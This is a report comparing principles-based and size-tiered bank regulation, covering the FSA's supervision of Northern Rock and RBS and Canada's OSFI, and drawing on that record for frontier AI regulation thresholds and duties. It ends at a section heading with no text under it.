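# Principles-based and tiered bank regulation before and after 2008, and what its record implies for frontier AI oversight

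## Principles, rules and thresholds

Governments regulate banks to keep them solvent, keep depositors' money available and stop banks from mistreating their customers. Legislators and agencies write the requirements, and officials called supervisors regularly examine how each bank meets them. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators in several countries had come to favour principles over detailed rules. Principles are broadly worded duties, and each bank had to work out how to apply them. Many regulators also set heavier duties for large banks than for small ones. The crisis badly damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation, but size tiers survived, and some countries added more of them. Legislators have since taken up both approaches for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

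### Capital and liquidity

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends the money to borrowers who repay it over years. This arrangement can fail in two ways. *Bank capital and liquidity* (Farag, Harland and Nixon, 2013), a Bank of England primer, explains both with a simplified balance sheet. The one below uses the same layout with invented figures.

| What the bank owns | | Where the money came from | |
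|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 10 | Customers' deposits | 70 |
| Loans | 90 | Short-term borrowing from investors | 25 |
| | | Capital | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **Total** | **100** |

Capital is the money shareholders paid for their shares, plus profits the bank has kept. It is a source of funding, not a reserve of cash, although people speak of banks "holding" it. Capital can absorb losses because the bank doesn't have to repay shareholders in full, as it must depositors. If borrowers fail to repay 6 of the 90, this bank owns 94 and owes 95, so it is insolvent. Liquidity is the ability to pay cash when it is due. Suppose every borrower pays on time but the investors decline to renew their 25. The bank has 10 in cash and needs another 15. If it sells loans in a hurry and buyers offer only three-quarters of their value, it must sell loans worth 20 to raise 15, and the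 loss of 5 wipes out its capital. Doubts about a bank's capital can also cause a liquidity problem, because they give its creditors a reason to withdraw.

Regulators usually express capital requirements as ratios. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, which gives 5% here. The risk-weighted ratio first multiplies each asset by a weight for its riskiness. With a weight of zero for cash and bonds and 50% for loans, risk-weighted assets come to 45 and the ratio to about 11%. Raising the weight on loans to 100% lowers the ratio to 5.6% without any change in the bank itself, so whoever sets the weights has a large influence on the ratio.

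### Rules and principles

A minimum ratio is a rule, a specific requirement that an official can check without much judgement. Once the law has defined capital and assets, the official can calculate whether a bank has a leverage ratio of at least 3%. Applying a principle takes more judgement. Julia Black's *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008) describes the eleven Principles for Business of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator. They are written in general, qualitative terms, and most concern behaviour, such as acting with integrity or with skill, care and diligence. An official cannot verify diligence by calculation, so a bank that gets a quarter of its funding from investors who may withdraw it next week has to decide for itself what diligence requires, and the regulator may later disagree.

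AI law also contains both rules and principles. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, cites a Utah law that requires chatbots in a variety of applications to identify themselves as synthetic. This requirement is a rule. The report also cites a Colorado law that places a duty of care, which is a principle, on developers and deployers of AI systems used in decision-making.

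In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) treated the choice between rules and standards as a question of cost. ("Standard" is the usual legal word for what financial regulators call a principle.) In Kaplow's analysis, the two differ in when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers who write a rule decide its content before anyone acts, so they must investigate the conduct in advance, which is expensive. Lawmakers who write a standard skip most of that work, but then everyone subject to it must work out what it requires, often with a lawyer, and a court or official must do so again in a dispute.

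Writing a rule requires investigation once, while a standard has to be interpreted each time it is applied, so which is cheaper depends on how often the requirement is used. If writing the rule costs *F* more than writing the standard, and each application of the standard costs *c* more than an application of the rule, the rule is cheaper overall once the number of applications exceeds *F*/*c*. For example, if the extra drafting costs £1 million and each use of the rule saves £2,000, the break-even point is 500 uses. A requirement that thousands of mortgage lenders apply every day passes that point on the first day, while a requirement for an exotic contract that two banks trade may never reach it.

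Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires, which favours rules. He also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. Much of rules' reputation for catching harmless conduct and missing harmful conduct comes from their simplicity, but a rule can be as detailed as its author likes. The comparison leaves out the fact that firms know their own compliance costs and regulators mostly do not. When an official applies a standard firm by firm, a bank therefore has reason to exaggerate how much a stricter reading would cost it.

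Black reports that the FSA favoured principles partly because detailed rules had not prevented firms from selling people unsuitable financial products. The FSA also argued that broad duties would last longer in a changing market, that senior managers might actually read them, and that firms would attend to the purpose of the law instead of its letter. Critics answered that principles leave firms unsure what is required, allow regulators to punish in hindsight and let lazy firms get away with the minimum. Black thinks supporters and critics can both be right about different parts of the same regime, and recommends combining principles with rules. Principles need supporting rules in some areas, and regulators need principles to catch firms that obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose.

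### The rulebook and the regulator

Black distinguishes formal from substantive principles-based regulation, which much of the argument about principles conflates. In the formal kind, principles dominate the rulebook and the detailed provisions derive from them. There may still be many detailed provisions, as in the FSA's handbook, which ran to several thousand pages. The substantive kind concerns how the regulator behaves. Officials repeatedly discuss with firms what a requirement is for, settle disputes by looking to its purpose, fit sanctions to the firm's attitude, and rely on the firm's own management and controls.

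*The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) shows that principles-based law and principles-based regulatory practice can each exist without the other. In Canada, the British Columbia Securities Commission rewrote its securities law around principles in 2004. The bill received Royal Assent, but the government never brought it into force. The Commission changed its practice anyway, and so ran a principles-based regime without a principles-based law in force.

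By contrast, when a regulator that relies on principles punishes every small infraction, firms face what Black calls interpretative risk, the danger that the final arbiter will reject their good-faith reading of a principle. They press for exact guidance, the regulator supplies it, and compliance soon becomes a matter of following a checklist. Even firms that get no such guidance may become very cautious and make little use of the flexibility the system was meant to offer.

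A regime's label is therefore weak evidence of how it worked in practice. When a bank fails under "principles-based" regulation, the wording of its duties may have been at fault, or supervisors may have trusted managers who did not deserve it, which could also happen under detailed rules. Drawing on the legal scholar Robert Baldwin, Black argues that negotiation, which principles make easier, suits firms that understand their obligations and want to meet them, while firms that neither know nor care need clear, fixed rules. Supervisors have to work out which kind of firm they are dealing with.

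### Why duties come in tiers

Supervisors cannot give every firm the same attention, and some firms can bear less paperwork than others. An opinion piece in American Banker, arguing for regulatory relief, cites a decade of surveys in which compliance took up 11% to 15.5% of payroll at the smallest community banks and 6% to 10% at the largest quarter of the banks surveyed. Compliance also took up 16.5% to 22% of data-processing budgets at the smallest banks, against 10% to 14% at the largest quarter. These figures are consistent with a largely fixed cost, since a bank with forty staff must read the same regulation as a bank with four thousand.

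Some bank failures also do more harm than others. When a small bank closes, its customers can usually go elsewhere, but the collapse of a very large bank can interrupt payments and credit, cause losses at the banks that lent to it, and start runs on others that seem to hold similar loans. Tiering, which bank regulators tend to call proportionality, concentrates the heavier duties and the scarce supervisors on the firms whose failure would do the most harm.

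There is less agreement on which requirements the lower tier should be spared. According to *Proportionality in banking regulation*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, proportionality in principle justifies only less complex requirements for small or simple banks. Those requirements need not be less demanding, since a small bank could face a capital ratio that is cruder but higher. In practice, regimes make different trade-offs. *Simple, resilient and proportional* (Beissinger, Coelho and Zamil, 2026) compares six jurisdictions and finds, for instance, that the European Union gives priority to cutting the compliance burden, partly through simpler reporting templates. The Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, does not define a small bank.

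Somebody still has to decide where stricter oversight begins, usually by setting a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a decision rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. One of their examples is the $250 billion in assets above which American banks face heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

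Any such threshold has two faults, and moving it fixes neither. First, risk rises gradually but the duties jump at the threshold, even though a bank with $249 billion in assets is about as dangerous as one with $251 billion. Second, the measured quantity is only a proxy for the danger. Total assets don't measure how likely a bank's depositors are to withdraw their money at the same time, so a bank well under the threshold with unstable funding and poor loans may be a greater hazard than a conservative bank above it. Firms can also respond to the threshold by staying just below it.

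Regulators accept all this because a better measure of risk often works less well as a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues give three practical tests for a threshold quantity: how early anyone can know it, how easily people can agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Asset totals do rather well on these tests, while "risk to the financial system" does badly on all three. They also note that an earlier AI law in New York left companies to decide whether they fell under it, and noncompliance was widespread.

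### Regulatory capture

Principles let officials decide what a duty means, and tiers require someone to set the thresholds. Both decisions are worth money to the firms they affect. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines regulatory capture as the consistent or repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

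That last condition is demanding. Carpenter and Moss want an account of the public interest that others can dispute, a shift in policy away from it, and industry action that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift. A rule that happens to suit banks is therefore not evidence of capture. They show how easily scholars settle for less. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon be US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the commission regulating railroads, because with age it would come to share the railroads' views. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it is an interested party's prediction and contains no evidence of what the commission later did. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. They call it weak if the regulation still does more good than harm, and strong if the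 public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing both it and its agency.

The material form works through things officials or agencies need. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) lists the familiar channels: an agency may depend on the firms it regulates for its funds, firms may support legislators who then put pressure on the agency, and officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Firms can also use information to influence an agency. An agency that relies on them for data it cannot check will tend to see what they show it, and they can overwhelm it with complex submissions that it must by law consider.

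Cultural capture doesn't require anyone to offer officials anything. Kwak argues that officials come to share the industry's outlook because they identify with its people, look up to them, or move in the same circles. He relies on laboratory experiments. In one, researchers named some participants "stars", supposedly for their scores on a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. He also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. When an executive introduced himself to an employee of the bank's regulator, thinking this was one of the visitors, the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

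Bargaining games among strangers differ considerably from bank examinations, and Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that culture decided the outcome. Officials who favoured deregulation before 2008 had respectable economic arguments for it and may simply have believed them.

### From banks to AI

Current AI laws combine broad duties with thresholds. The European Union's AI Act by default treats a model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps), as Bommasani and colleagues describe. American state laws on frontier AI also set thresholds based on a developer's revenue. The central safety duties above these thresholds are broadly worded. Developers must assess and manage severe risks, but the laws leave much of the detail to them. These laws are too new to have much of a record. This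 report draws on bank regulation because bank regulators have used both broad duties and thresholds for decades, through good years and a major crisis.

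## Britain's FSA, Northern Rock and RBS

The FSA supervised tens of thousands of firms, from international banks to small financial advisers, and before the crisis it was the best-known advocate of principles-based regulation. Several banks it supervised then failed, and it published detailed examinations of its own work on two of them, the mortgage lender Northern Rock and the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), one of the largest banks in the world. Its supervisors had neglected Northern Rock, but RBS failed even though they had given it a good deal of attention, in the way their managers wanted.

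### How the FSA supervised banks

The eleven Principles of the Financial Services Authority (FSA) were legally binding, so in theory the FSA could punish a bank for breaking one without citing a detailed rule. Day to day, supervisors relied on a scoring system and on the bank's own managers. The FSA board's report, *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), explains how this worked.

The scoring system was called ARROW. Supervisors first estimated impact, the harm that trouble at a firm could do, mostly from figures in its regulatory returns. They then estimated the probability of trouble, starting from the risks in the firm's business and adjusting for the quality of its management, controls and capital. Impact multiplied by probability gave the overall risk, which determined how closely the FSA watched the firm. A big bank usually had a full assessment every two years, ending with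 a letter to its board and a list of problems to fix. Between assessments, supervisors held scheduled meetings with senior managers, which the FSA called "close and continuous" supervision. A separate department collected the bank's capital and liquidity figures and told the supervisors only about breaches and other warning signs.

The adjustment for management and controls meant that supervisors who trusted a bank's controls gave it a lower score and looked at it less, so they had fewer chances to find out that the controls were poor. They also relied on the bank's own compliance, risk and audit staff to report problems. They did not see it as their job to question the bank's strategy, which they left to its board.

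In 2006 the FSA began offering this trust as a reward called the "regulatory dividend". A well-run firm that dealt openly with the FSA could expect fewer assessments, a shorter list of problems to fix and possibly lower capital requirements. The FSA later called the idea flawed, because firms could earn the dividend with cooperation and controls that should have been the minimum.

Politicians wanted supervision of this kind. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then chancellor of the exchequer, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". Two days later the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained in a speech that heavy-handed supervision by the FSA was holding back business. Callum McCarthy, the FSA's chairman, wrote to Blair in June to correct him. He assured Blair that the FSA supervised its largest banks with a fraction of the resources American regulators devoted to comparable ones. For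 example, the FSA had a team of six supervising HSBC. The FSA's board saw a copy of the letter and did not object.

In the 2011 report, the FSA was explaining its own failure, so it had a reason to emphasize political pressure. But the speeches and the letter are on the record, as are the board's agendas. The FSA's board discussed 61 major topics between January 2006 and July 2007, and one of them concerned the soundness of banks. Board members spent much of their time on how firms treated customers, after years of scandals over mis-sold pensions and investments. Like most central bankers at the time, they thought the financial system had become more stable.

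### Northern Rock

Northern Rock had been a building society, a lender owned by its members, and it still mainly lent to people buying homes. It was a medium-sized bank with about 2% of sterling bank deposits. Unusually, it raised most of its money from investors instead of savers so that it could grow quickly. It packaged mortgages into securities and sold them, issued bonds backed by mortgages, and borrowed in the wholesale markets, where banks and other institutions lend each other large sums, often for short periods.

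In August 2007 those markets seized up. Northern Rock could not finance another sale of securities or renew its short-term loans, and it asked the Bank of England for emergency support. News of the request leaked, and on Friday 14 September depositors began queuing outside its branches. *Reflections on Northern Rock* (Shin, 2009) dates the previous British bank run to 1866. Joining the queue made sense, because deposit insurance covered the first £2,000 in full but only 90% of the next £33,000. A saver with £35,000 could lose £3,300 if the bank failed.

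However, the queues formed after investors had already begun to withdraw their money, out of public view. GlobalCapital's *Old Money* puts the fall in Northern Rock's short-term borrowing between June and December 2007 at £15 billion, or 57%. Retail customers withdrew another £14 billion by December, also 57%. Northern Rock had little capital for its size and depended on institutions for short-term money. In Shin's analysis, the sale of packaged mortgages was not an immediate cause of the failure.

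The Treasury guaranteed the bank's deposits in September and later extended its guarantees to more of the bank's borrowing. The guarantees covered up to £51 billion (National Audit Office, 2009). In February 2008 the government nationalised the bank. The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* mainly blamed the directors for a "reckless business model" but also criticised the FSA.

By then the FSA's internal auditors were examining how it had supervised Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007. In March 2008 the FSA published a summary of their findings, which identified four failings. Supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about the weakness of their business model as markets changed. The FSA's managers had not properly checked the supervisors' work. The FSA had also assigned too few people to the bank and had not made full use of the risk information it already had.

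In February 2006 an FSA panel decided that Northern Rock could go three years between full risk reviews instead of two, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. The FSA gave the bank no list of problems to fix, so its supervision depended heavily on scheduled meetings. Moore (2008), in *The blame game*, reports that there were none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in part of 2007. Five of the eight took place on a single day, and two were telephone calls. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings over the same part of 2007.

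Until June 2006, Northern Rock was supervised by an FSA department that dealt mainly with insurance companies. It then passed to a team whose only other major firm was also an insurer, and was grouped with the other banks in February 2007. None of the three heads of department responsible for it met its senior management in the period under review. Contrary to normal practice, the supervisors kept no formal records of key meetings, so the auditors could not tell whether the analysis behind the three-year gap was sound, as The CFO notes. FSA procedure did not require supervisors to give the risk panel any developed financial analysis, so the panel never saw how far Northern Rock's funding differed from that of its competitors.

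In the same announcement, the FSA's board reaffirmed its support for "outcomes-focused, more principles-based regulation". It repeated that a firm's board and managers are primarily responsible for its soundness, and added that acceptable supervision might not have changed the outcome. The last point is plausible for the summer of 2007, when Northern Rock had no quick way to replace its funding, but less convincing for 2005 or 2006, when supervisors still had time to press the bank to borrow for longer periods or grow more slowly.

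The Financial Services Authority promised more supervisors for large firms, a minimum team size for each, better training and closer attention to liquidity. It also described Northern Rock as an extreme case that did not reflect its general practice. RBS, which the FSA had supervised according to that general practice, failed just over six months later.

### Royal Bank of Scotland

At the end of 2007 RBS employed 226,400 people and operated in more than 50 countries. Investors lost confidence in it after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and by 7 October RBS could no longer borrow enough to fund itself and needed emergency loans from the Bank of England. The government then bought a stake in the bank, putting in £45.5 billion of new capital. The Financial Services Authority reported that by December 2011 the stake was worth about £20 billion.

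The FSA found that RBS met the legal minimum for capital from 2005 until it failed. The FSA's reviewers recalculated the bank's capital at the end of 2007 using the stricter definitions of Basel III, the international standard agreed in 2010. They put its core capital, mostly shareholders' money, at about 2% of risk-weighted assets. Basel III sets a minimum of 4.5%, and the largest banks need about 9.5% in normal times to pay dividends freely. The comparison is a little unfair, since RBS would have behaved differently under different rules, but it shows roughly how small a loss the bank could absorb.

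The FSA gave liquidity even lower priority. In 2003 it acknowledged weaknesses in its liquidity regime, which concentrated on sterling, but in April 2004 it decided not to consult on changes, partly because it put capital reform first. RBS borrowed heavily overnight and in other currencies. Basel III later required banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The FSA estimated that in August 2008 RBS held between 18% and 32% of that amount. To meet that requirement, RBS would have needed another £125 billion to £166 billion of such assets, or much less short-term borrowing.

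RBS had made both weaknesses worse in October 2007 by leading a group of banks that bought the Dutch bank ABN AMRO for €71.1 billion. RBS's share was €27.2 billion. It had first planned to pay €12.3 billion of this in cash but raised that to €22 billion, and it financed the purchase mainly with debt, most of it short-term. RBS did not need the FSA's approval for the deal. Supervisors spent a lot of time on it, but they focused much of their attention on which country's regulator would take the lead if a rival bid from Barclays succeeded.

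The team supervising all this was very small. In February 2007 the FSA merged it with the Barclays team, so the figures below for the period between the merger and 2011 are half the combined team's size.

| Date | Managers | Team members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| October 2006 | 1 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| September 2007 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| October 2007 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| October 2008 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
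| June 2011 | 3 | 20 | 23 |

After the merger, one person at the FSA covered the investment banking of both RBS and Barclays, although RBS's investment bank held more than half of its assets. That person left in September 2007, and a colleague covered the work on top of other duties until the FSA found a replacement at the end of April 2008.

Even so, the FSA held 511 meetings with RBS between 2005 and the bank's failure, compared with an average of 472 for the largest British banking groups. But only 119 of the RBS meetings were part of the formal "close and continuous" programme, compared with an average of 204 for those groups.

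In 2005 the supervisors also identified RBS's large and fast-growing portfolio of commercial property loans as a key risk, and they considered capping the bank's commercial lending. They decided that growth targets were a matter for the bank's executives and board, and instead asked RBS to improve its stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe downturn. As was usual, they showed a draft of their letter to RBS's chief executive before sending it, and they accepted a change that may have weakened their warning about corporate lending. RBS's board seemed slow to engage with the stress tests, but the FSA did not reconsider a cap. Between 2007 and 2010 RBS lost £32.5 billion on bad loans, particularly in commercial property. Its credit trading losses, which attracted more attention, came to £17.7 billion.

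On 25 October 2007, six weeks after the run on Northern Rock, the FSA wrote to RBS's board and granted the bank a regulatory dividend. The list of problems to fix had shrunk from 42 items in 2005 to 16. The purchase of ABN AMRO had closed eight days earlier. The supervisors planned to assess its risks in the second half of 2008, but the crisis came first.

The Financial Services Authority concluded that Northern Rock's supervisors had fallen well short of its standards. By contrast, it found that RBS's supervisors had mostly done what its own senior management expected of them, but that the approach senior management had designed was inadequate. The RBS supervisors' one clear lapse was that they never established exactly how much capital the bank had at the end of March 2008.

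The lack of financial analysis in the FSA's supervision of Northern Rock was also a fault in its procedures, so this contrast is too simple, but it still matters for the choice of remedy. More diligent supervisors might have challenged Northern Rock in time. At RBS, more diligence of the same kind would probably have meant more meetings about controls, with nobody examining the loans.

### Why the FSA sanctioned nobody at RBS

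The FSA imposed no penalty on anyone for the failure of RBS. Johnny Cameron, who had run RBS's investment bank, agreed in May 2010 not to take another senior role or full-time job in the financial industry. In return, the FSA agreed not to pursue disciplinary action against him. It made no finding that he had broken its rules, and he admitted no wrongdoing.

By law, the FSA could discipline a manager only for personal fault. It had to show that the manager had acted deliberately or had fallen below a standard of behaviour that was reasonable in the circumstances at the time. The bank's failure or a decision that turned out badly was not enough.

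For example, when RBS bought ABN AMRO, it had little information for due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before a purchase. Apart from information on an American subsidiary that RBS did not end up buying, ABN AMRO gave it "two lever arch folders and a CD". RBS asked for more and mostly failed to get it. In 2000 it had bought the bank NatWest without due diligence, and most of the surprises had been pleasant. "I think that lulled us into a sense of complacency," Cameron told investigators.

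The Financial Services Authority's lawyers concluded that RBS's checks were insufficient for such a large and risky deal, but that they could not win a case over them. This was because no code or standard laid down how much checking a bidder should do, and limited checks were normal in contested takeovers, where the target has little reason to help. RBS had also told investors that its checks were limited, and its board had taken legal advice. The lawyers also doubted that fuller checks would have stopped the deal, because RBS owned similar assets itself and wasn't worried about them.

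One of the FSA's Principles required skill, care and diligence, and the FSA considered RBS's diligence inadequate, yet it could do nothing. Without a written standard, its lawyers had to compare RBS with other bidders, who did equally little. A regulator that enforces a broad duty by comparing firms can punish one that falls behind its competitors, but it will struggle to act when the whole industry is careless. The FSA's earlier tolerance also protected RBS. The FSA's lawyers judged the bank's conduct partly by how the FSA had handled such matters at the time, and thought it would be unfair to apply stricter standards afterwards.

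A precise rule does not guarantee enforcement either. From April 2006 to July 2007, an internal error left RBS below the minimum for a sterling liquidity ratio. RBS reported the mistake and the FSA dealt with it informally. The breach was clear but small, and it had little to do with the bank's failure.

Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, argued that ordinary company law was too lenient for banks, since the public pays when they fail. He suggested that Parliament could make executives strictly liable for the consequences of poor decisions, though this might be unjust and deter good people from working in banks. Alternatively, executives of a failed bank could automatically lose their deferred pay, and regulators could automatically ban them from senior posts unless they showed that they had tried to fix the problems.

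### Were the principles to blame?

There is a reasonable case that the FSA's move towards principles contributed to its supervisory failures. As part of that move, the FSA introduced the "regulatory dividend", which meant lighter supervision for well-managed firms. It told supervisors to rely on banks' senior managers, and it merged the RBS and Barclays teams while it was promoting this approach. When RBS failed, the broad duties were almost useless for punishing anyone.

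But the FSA also had several thousand pages of detailed provisions, and Black observes that detailed, rules-based regulation did not do particularly well in the crisis either. RBS, for example, met its capital requirement, a numerical minimum written by international committees, while holding far too little capital. During 2006 and 2007 the FSA's specialists spent much of their time on Basel II, the new capital rules that let banks use their own risk models, and this work did nothing to make RBS safer.

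According to Black, the FSA had staked so much of its reputation on principles that it had to withdraw them and relaunch its approach as "outcome based regulation". The board had already called its philosophy "outcomes-focused" in March 2008, when it was still defending that philosophy.

The legal scholar Cristie Ford gives a fuller defence of principles in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (2010). She argues that they only work if the regulator takes an active and sceptical part in deciding what they require. Otherwise, firms end up regulating themselves. Ford names three conditions for success. Regulators need enough staff, information and expertise to stand up to the industry. They have to deal with the complexity of modern finance and stop assuming that innovation is beneficial. They also need more independence from the industry and a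 wider range of people, to guard against groupthink.

The FSA's supervision of RBS failed the first condition badly and probably the other two. Before August 2007 its supervisors did little basic analysis of what RBS owned, and with five people they could hardly have done much more. The problem with Ford's defence is that supporters of almost any failed system can say that officials carried it out badly. The poor execution was also partly deliberate. The FSA had promised firms lighter supervision as a benefit of principles-based regulation, so it is hard to treat its thin staffing as unrelated to that approach.

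Canada's bank supervisor also relied heavily on principles, however, and none of the country's big banks failed, so principles alone cannot explain the failures in Britain. It seems more likely that they made the FSA's other weaknesses more damaging. A broad duty has little effect on a bank until an official decides the bank has breached it and insists on a change. The FSA had few officials to do this and encouraged them to defer to the bank's board. A fixed limit on short-term borrowing could have restrained RBS even with only five supervisors, and Ford accepts that some requirements, such as those on capital, may work best as fixed rules. But the FSA would have had to set that limit before the crisis, when it considered liquidity a minor concern.

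### After the FSA

The FSA changed its supervision before it was abolished. From 2010 it examined the eight largest deposit-takers over a two-year cycle, covering their business models, risk management, governance, capital and liquidity, whether or not anything seemed wrong. More than 50 supervisors and specialists worked on the assessment of RBS. The FSA reported that its number of risk specialists rose from 87 in October 2008 to 253 in June 2011.

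In 2013 the government replaced the FSA with two bodies. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), now part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. This separation should stop mis-selling scandals from drawing bank supervisors away from capital and liquidity. The PRA calls its approach judgement-led, meaning that its supervisors form their own view of whether a bank is safe and try to act before it breaks a rule. They still enforce broad duties, including a duty to act prudently, but alongside the higher capital and liquidity minimums of Basel III.

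The Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, deals with part of the enforcement problem. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a requirement, regulators can punish the manager in charge of that area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally meant to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began, so regulators must prove that a manager did not. If the ABN AMRO deal were repeated, regulators would know which executive to hold responsible, but they would still have to show that relying on two folders and a CD for due diligence was unreasonable.

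Britain has gone back to principles for the treatment of customers. The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, added a twelfth Principle requiring firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA supports it with rules and long guidance on products, prices, communication and customer service. This resembles the mixture of principles and supporting rules that Black recommended in 2008.

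Political concern about the burden of regulation has returned as well. The FSA had a legal duty to consider Britain's competitiveness. Parliament dropped this duty when it created the PRA and FCA, then in 2023 gave both bodies a secondary objective to support competitiveness and growth. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed simplifying the Senior Managers Regime, aiming to halve its burden on firms. In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for banks' main capital requirements from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%. A change like that is at least public, whereas in October 2007 the public had no way of knowing that the FSA's RBS team had shrunk to four and a half people.

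## Canada's banks in 2008

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), also called its approach principles-based, and like the FSA it relied heavily on banks' own managers. But no large Canadian bank failed in the crisis, and the government did not have to put capital into any of them. Only one of the six largest reported an annual loss, in 2008, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Intensity and Effectiveness of Federal Bank Supervision in Canada* (2014). Alan Bones, Canada's ambassador to Iceland, said in *Regulation and Supervision of the Canadian Financial System* (2009) that Canadian banks had raised close to C$14 billion of new capital from private investors by June 2009, and that the major ones had not cut their dividends.

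### How OSFI worked

Parliament created OSFI in 1987, after two regional banks failed, and in 1996 gave it a duty to intervene early in troubled institutions. "We couldn't wait until all the evidence was in," John Palmer, its head at the time, later told Maclean's (2010). The Irish Times' *'Enforcement' is the key to keeping institutions in check* reports that OSFI had about 500 staff for 475 institutions and 1,200 pension funds. But six banks did about 90% of the country's banking, so OSFI could concentrate on them. Its officials regularly met the banks' directors, chief risk officers and internal auditors, which OSFI called "close touch" supervision.

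Julie Dickson, who led OSFI through the crisis, described much of this work as "reliance-based" in *Q&A*, an interview with the trade magazine Risk. OSFI relied on senior managers and boards, she said, "but we test whether we can rely on them". She added that American regulators had far more supervisors per institution. The FSA's chairman had told Tony Blair much the same about his own agency in 2005, so thin staffing does not distinguish Canada from Britain, though the testing may. Dickson told The Irish Times that her officials read everything the banks' boards saw and went through loan books to check how the banks rated each loan. FSA supervisors did little analysis of that kind at RBS.

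Most of this account comes from Dickson herself. The IMF also called Canadian supervision "very effective and intrusive", but its assessor, Jonathan Fiechter, studied OSFI in 2013. By then OSFI had about 50% more supervisory staff than in 2007, and Fiechter cautioned that it might have improved some of its practices after watching other countries' banks fail.

When OSFI found a serious weakness in a bank, it "staged" the bank by placing it on a four-step scale. Stage 1 was an early warning, and at stage 4 OSFI could take control of the bank and seek a court order to wind it up. OSFI sent a staged bank a formal letter, with copies to its directors and external auditor, then reviewed it more often and imposed a surcharge to cover the cost of those reviews. OSFI rarely fined anyone. Dickson thought staging worked largely through embarrassment, since chief executives disliked telling their boards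 that they had a problem with the regulator.

OSFI could not issue binding regulations, so it published guidelines, which did not need the government's approval. Ignoring a guideline was not in itself illegal, but OSFI took it as a sign that the bank was failing to meet the broader legal standard behind the guideline, which OSFI had the powers to enforce. Bankers told the IMF that they treated guidelines as regulations.

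Some of OSFI's guidance was broad. On corporate governance, for example, it left boards room to decide how to meet its expectations, as Dickson's successor explained in *Remarks by Superintendent Jeremy Rudin to the C.D. Howe Institute*. But OSFI gave numbers for capital. It expected banks to have total capital of at least 10% of risk-weighted assets, compared with an international minimum of 8%. For tier 1, the better-quality part of capital, it expected 7% instead of 4%, and at least three-quarters of that had to be common equity. In July 2007 the six largest banks averaged 12.3% for total capital and 9.6% for tier 1, according to Bones.

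Dickson also credited OSFI's mandate, telling *Risk* that it concerned only solvency and, unlike the mandates of some other regulators, never mentioned competitiveness. She overstated the difference, because OSFI's governing law required OSFI to have "due regard" to firms' need to compete effectively and take reasonable risks. She had described this requirement herself in a 2008 speech, *Remarks by Superintendent Julie Dickson, OSFI, to the Financial Services Institute*.

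### The assets-to-capital multiple

Canadian banks also faced a hard limit on leverage that left little to judgement. OSFI normally capped a bank's assets-to-capital multiple (total assets divided by total capital) at 20, which meant capital of at least 5% of assets. OSFI could let a bank go up to 23, and it set much lower caps for small banks and new entrants. The deposit insurer charged banks more once they passed 85% of their caps.

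Two invented banks, each with capital of 10, show what the cap added to a risk-weighted requirement.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 500 of top-rated securities | 200 of business loans |
| Risk weight | 20% | 100% |
| Risk-weighted assets | 100 | 200 |
| Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | 10% | 5% |
| Assets-to-capital multiple | 50 | 20 |

Bank A meets OSFI's 10% target, but a 2% fall in the value of its securities would wipe out its capital. To comply with the cap, it must either sell securities worth 300 or raise its capital from 10 to 25. Either change would let it survive any fall of less than 5%. Bank B is within the cap but has only half the capital that the risk-weighted target requires. The cap limits the damage if the risk weights are wrong, and the weights stop a bank from using its whole allowance under the cap for risky loans. Dickson told *Risk* that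 nobody can measure risk with complete accuracy, and that having both measures "helps us sleep at night".

The IMF inferred from the banks' fairly stable leverage that they managed their business to stay below the limit. It is less clear how much the limit made them differ from foreign banks. Bones put the major Canadian banks' average multiple at 18, compared with more than 25 at major American and British investment banks and more than 30 in Europe. But when the IMF divided assets by shareholders' equity, Canadian banks were much closer to British and European banks, and more leveraged than American ones. The two comparisons differ partly because the multiple uses total capital, which includes some long-term debt as well as equity.

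### Other reasons the banks survived

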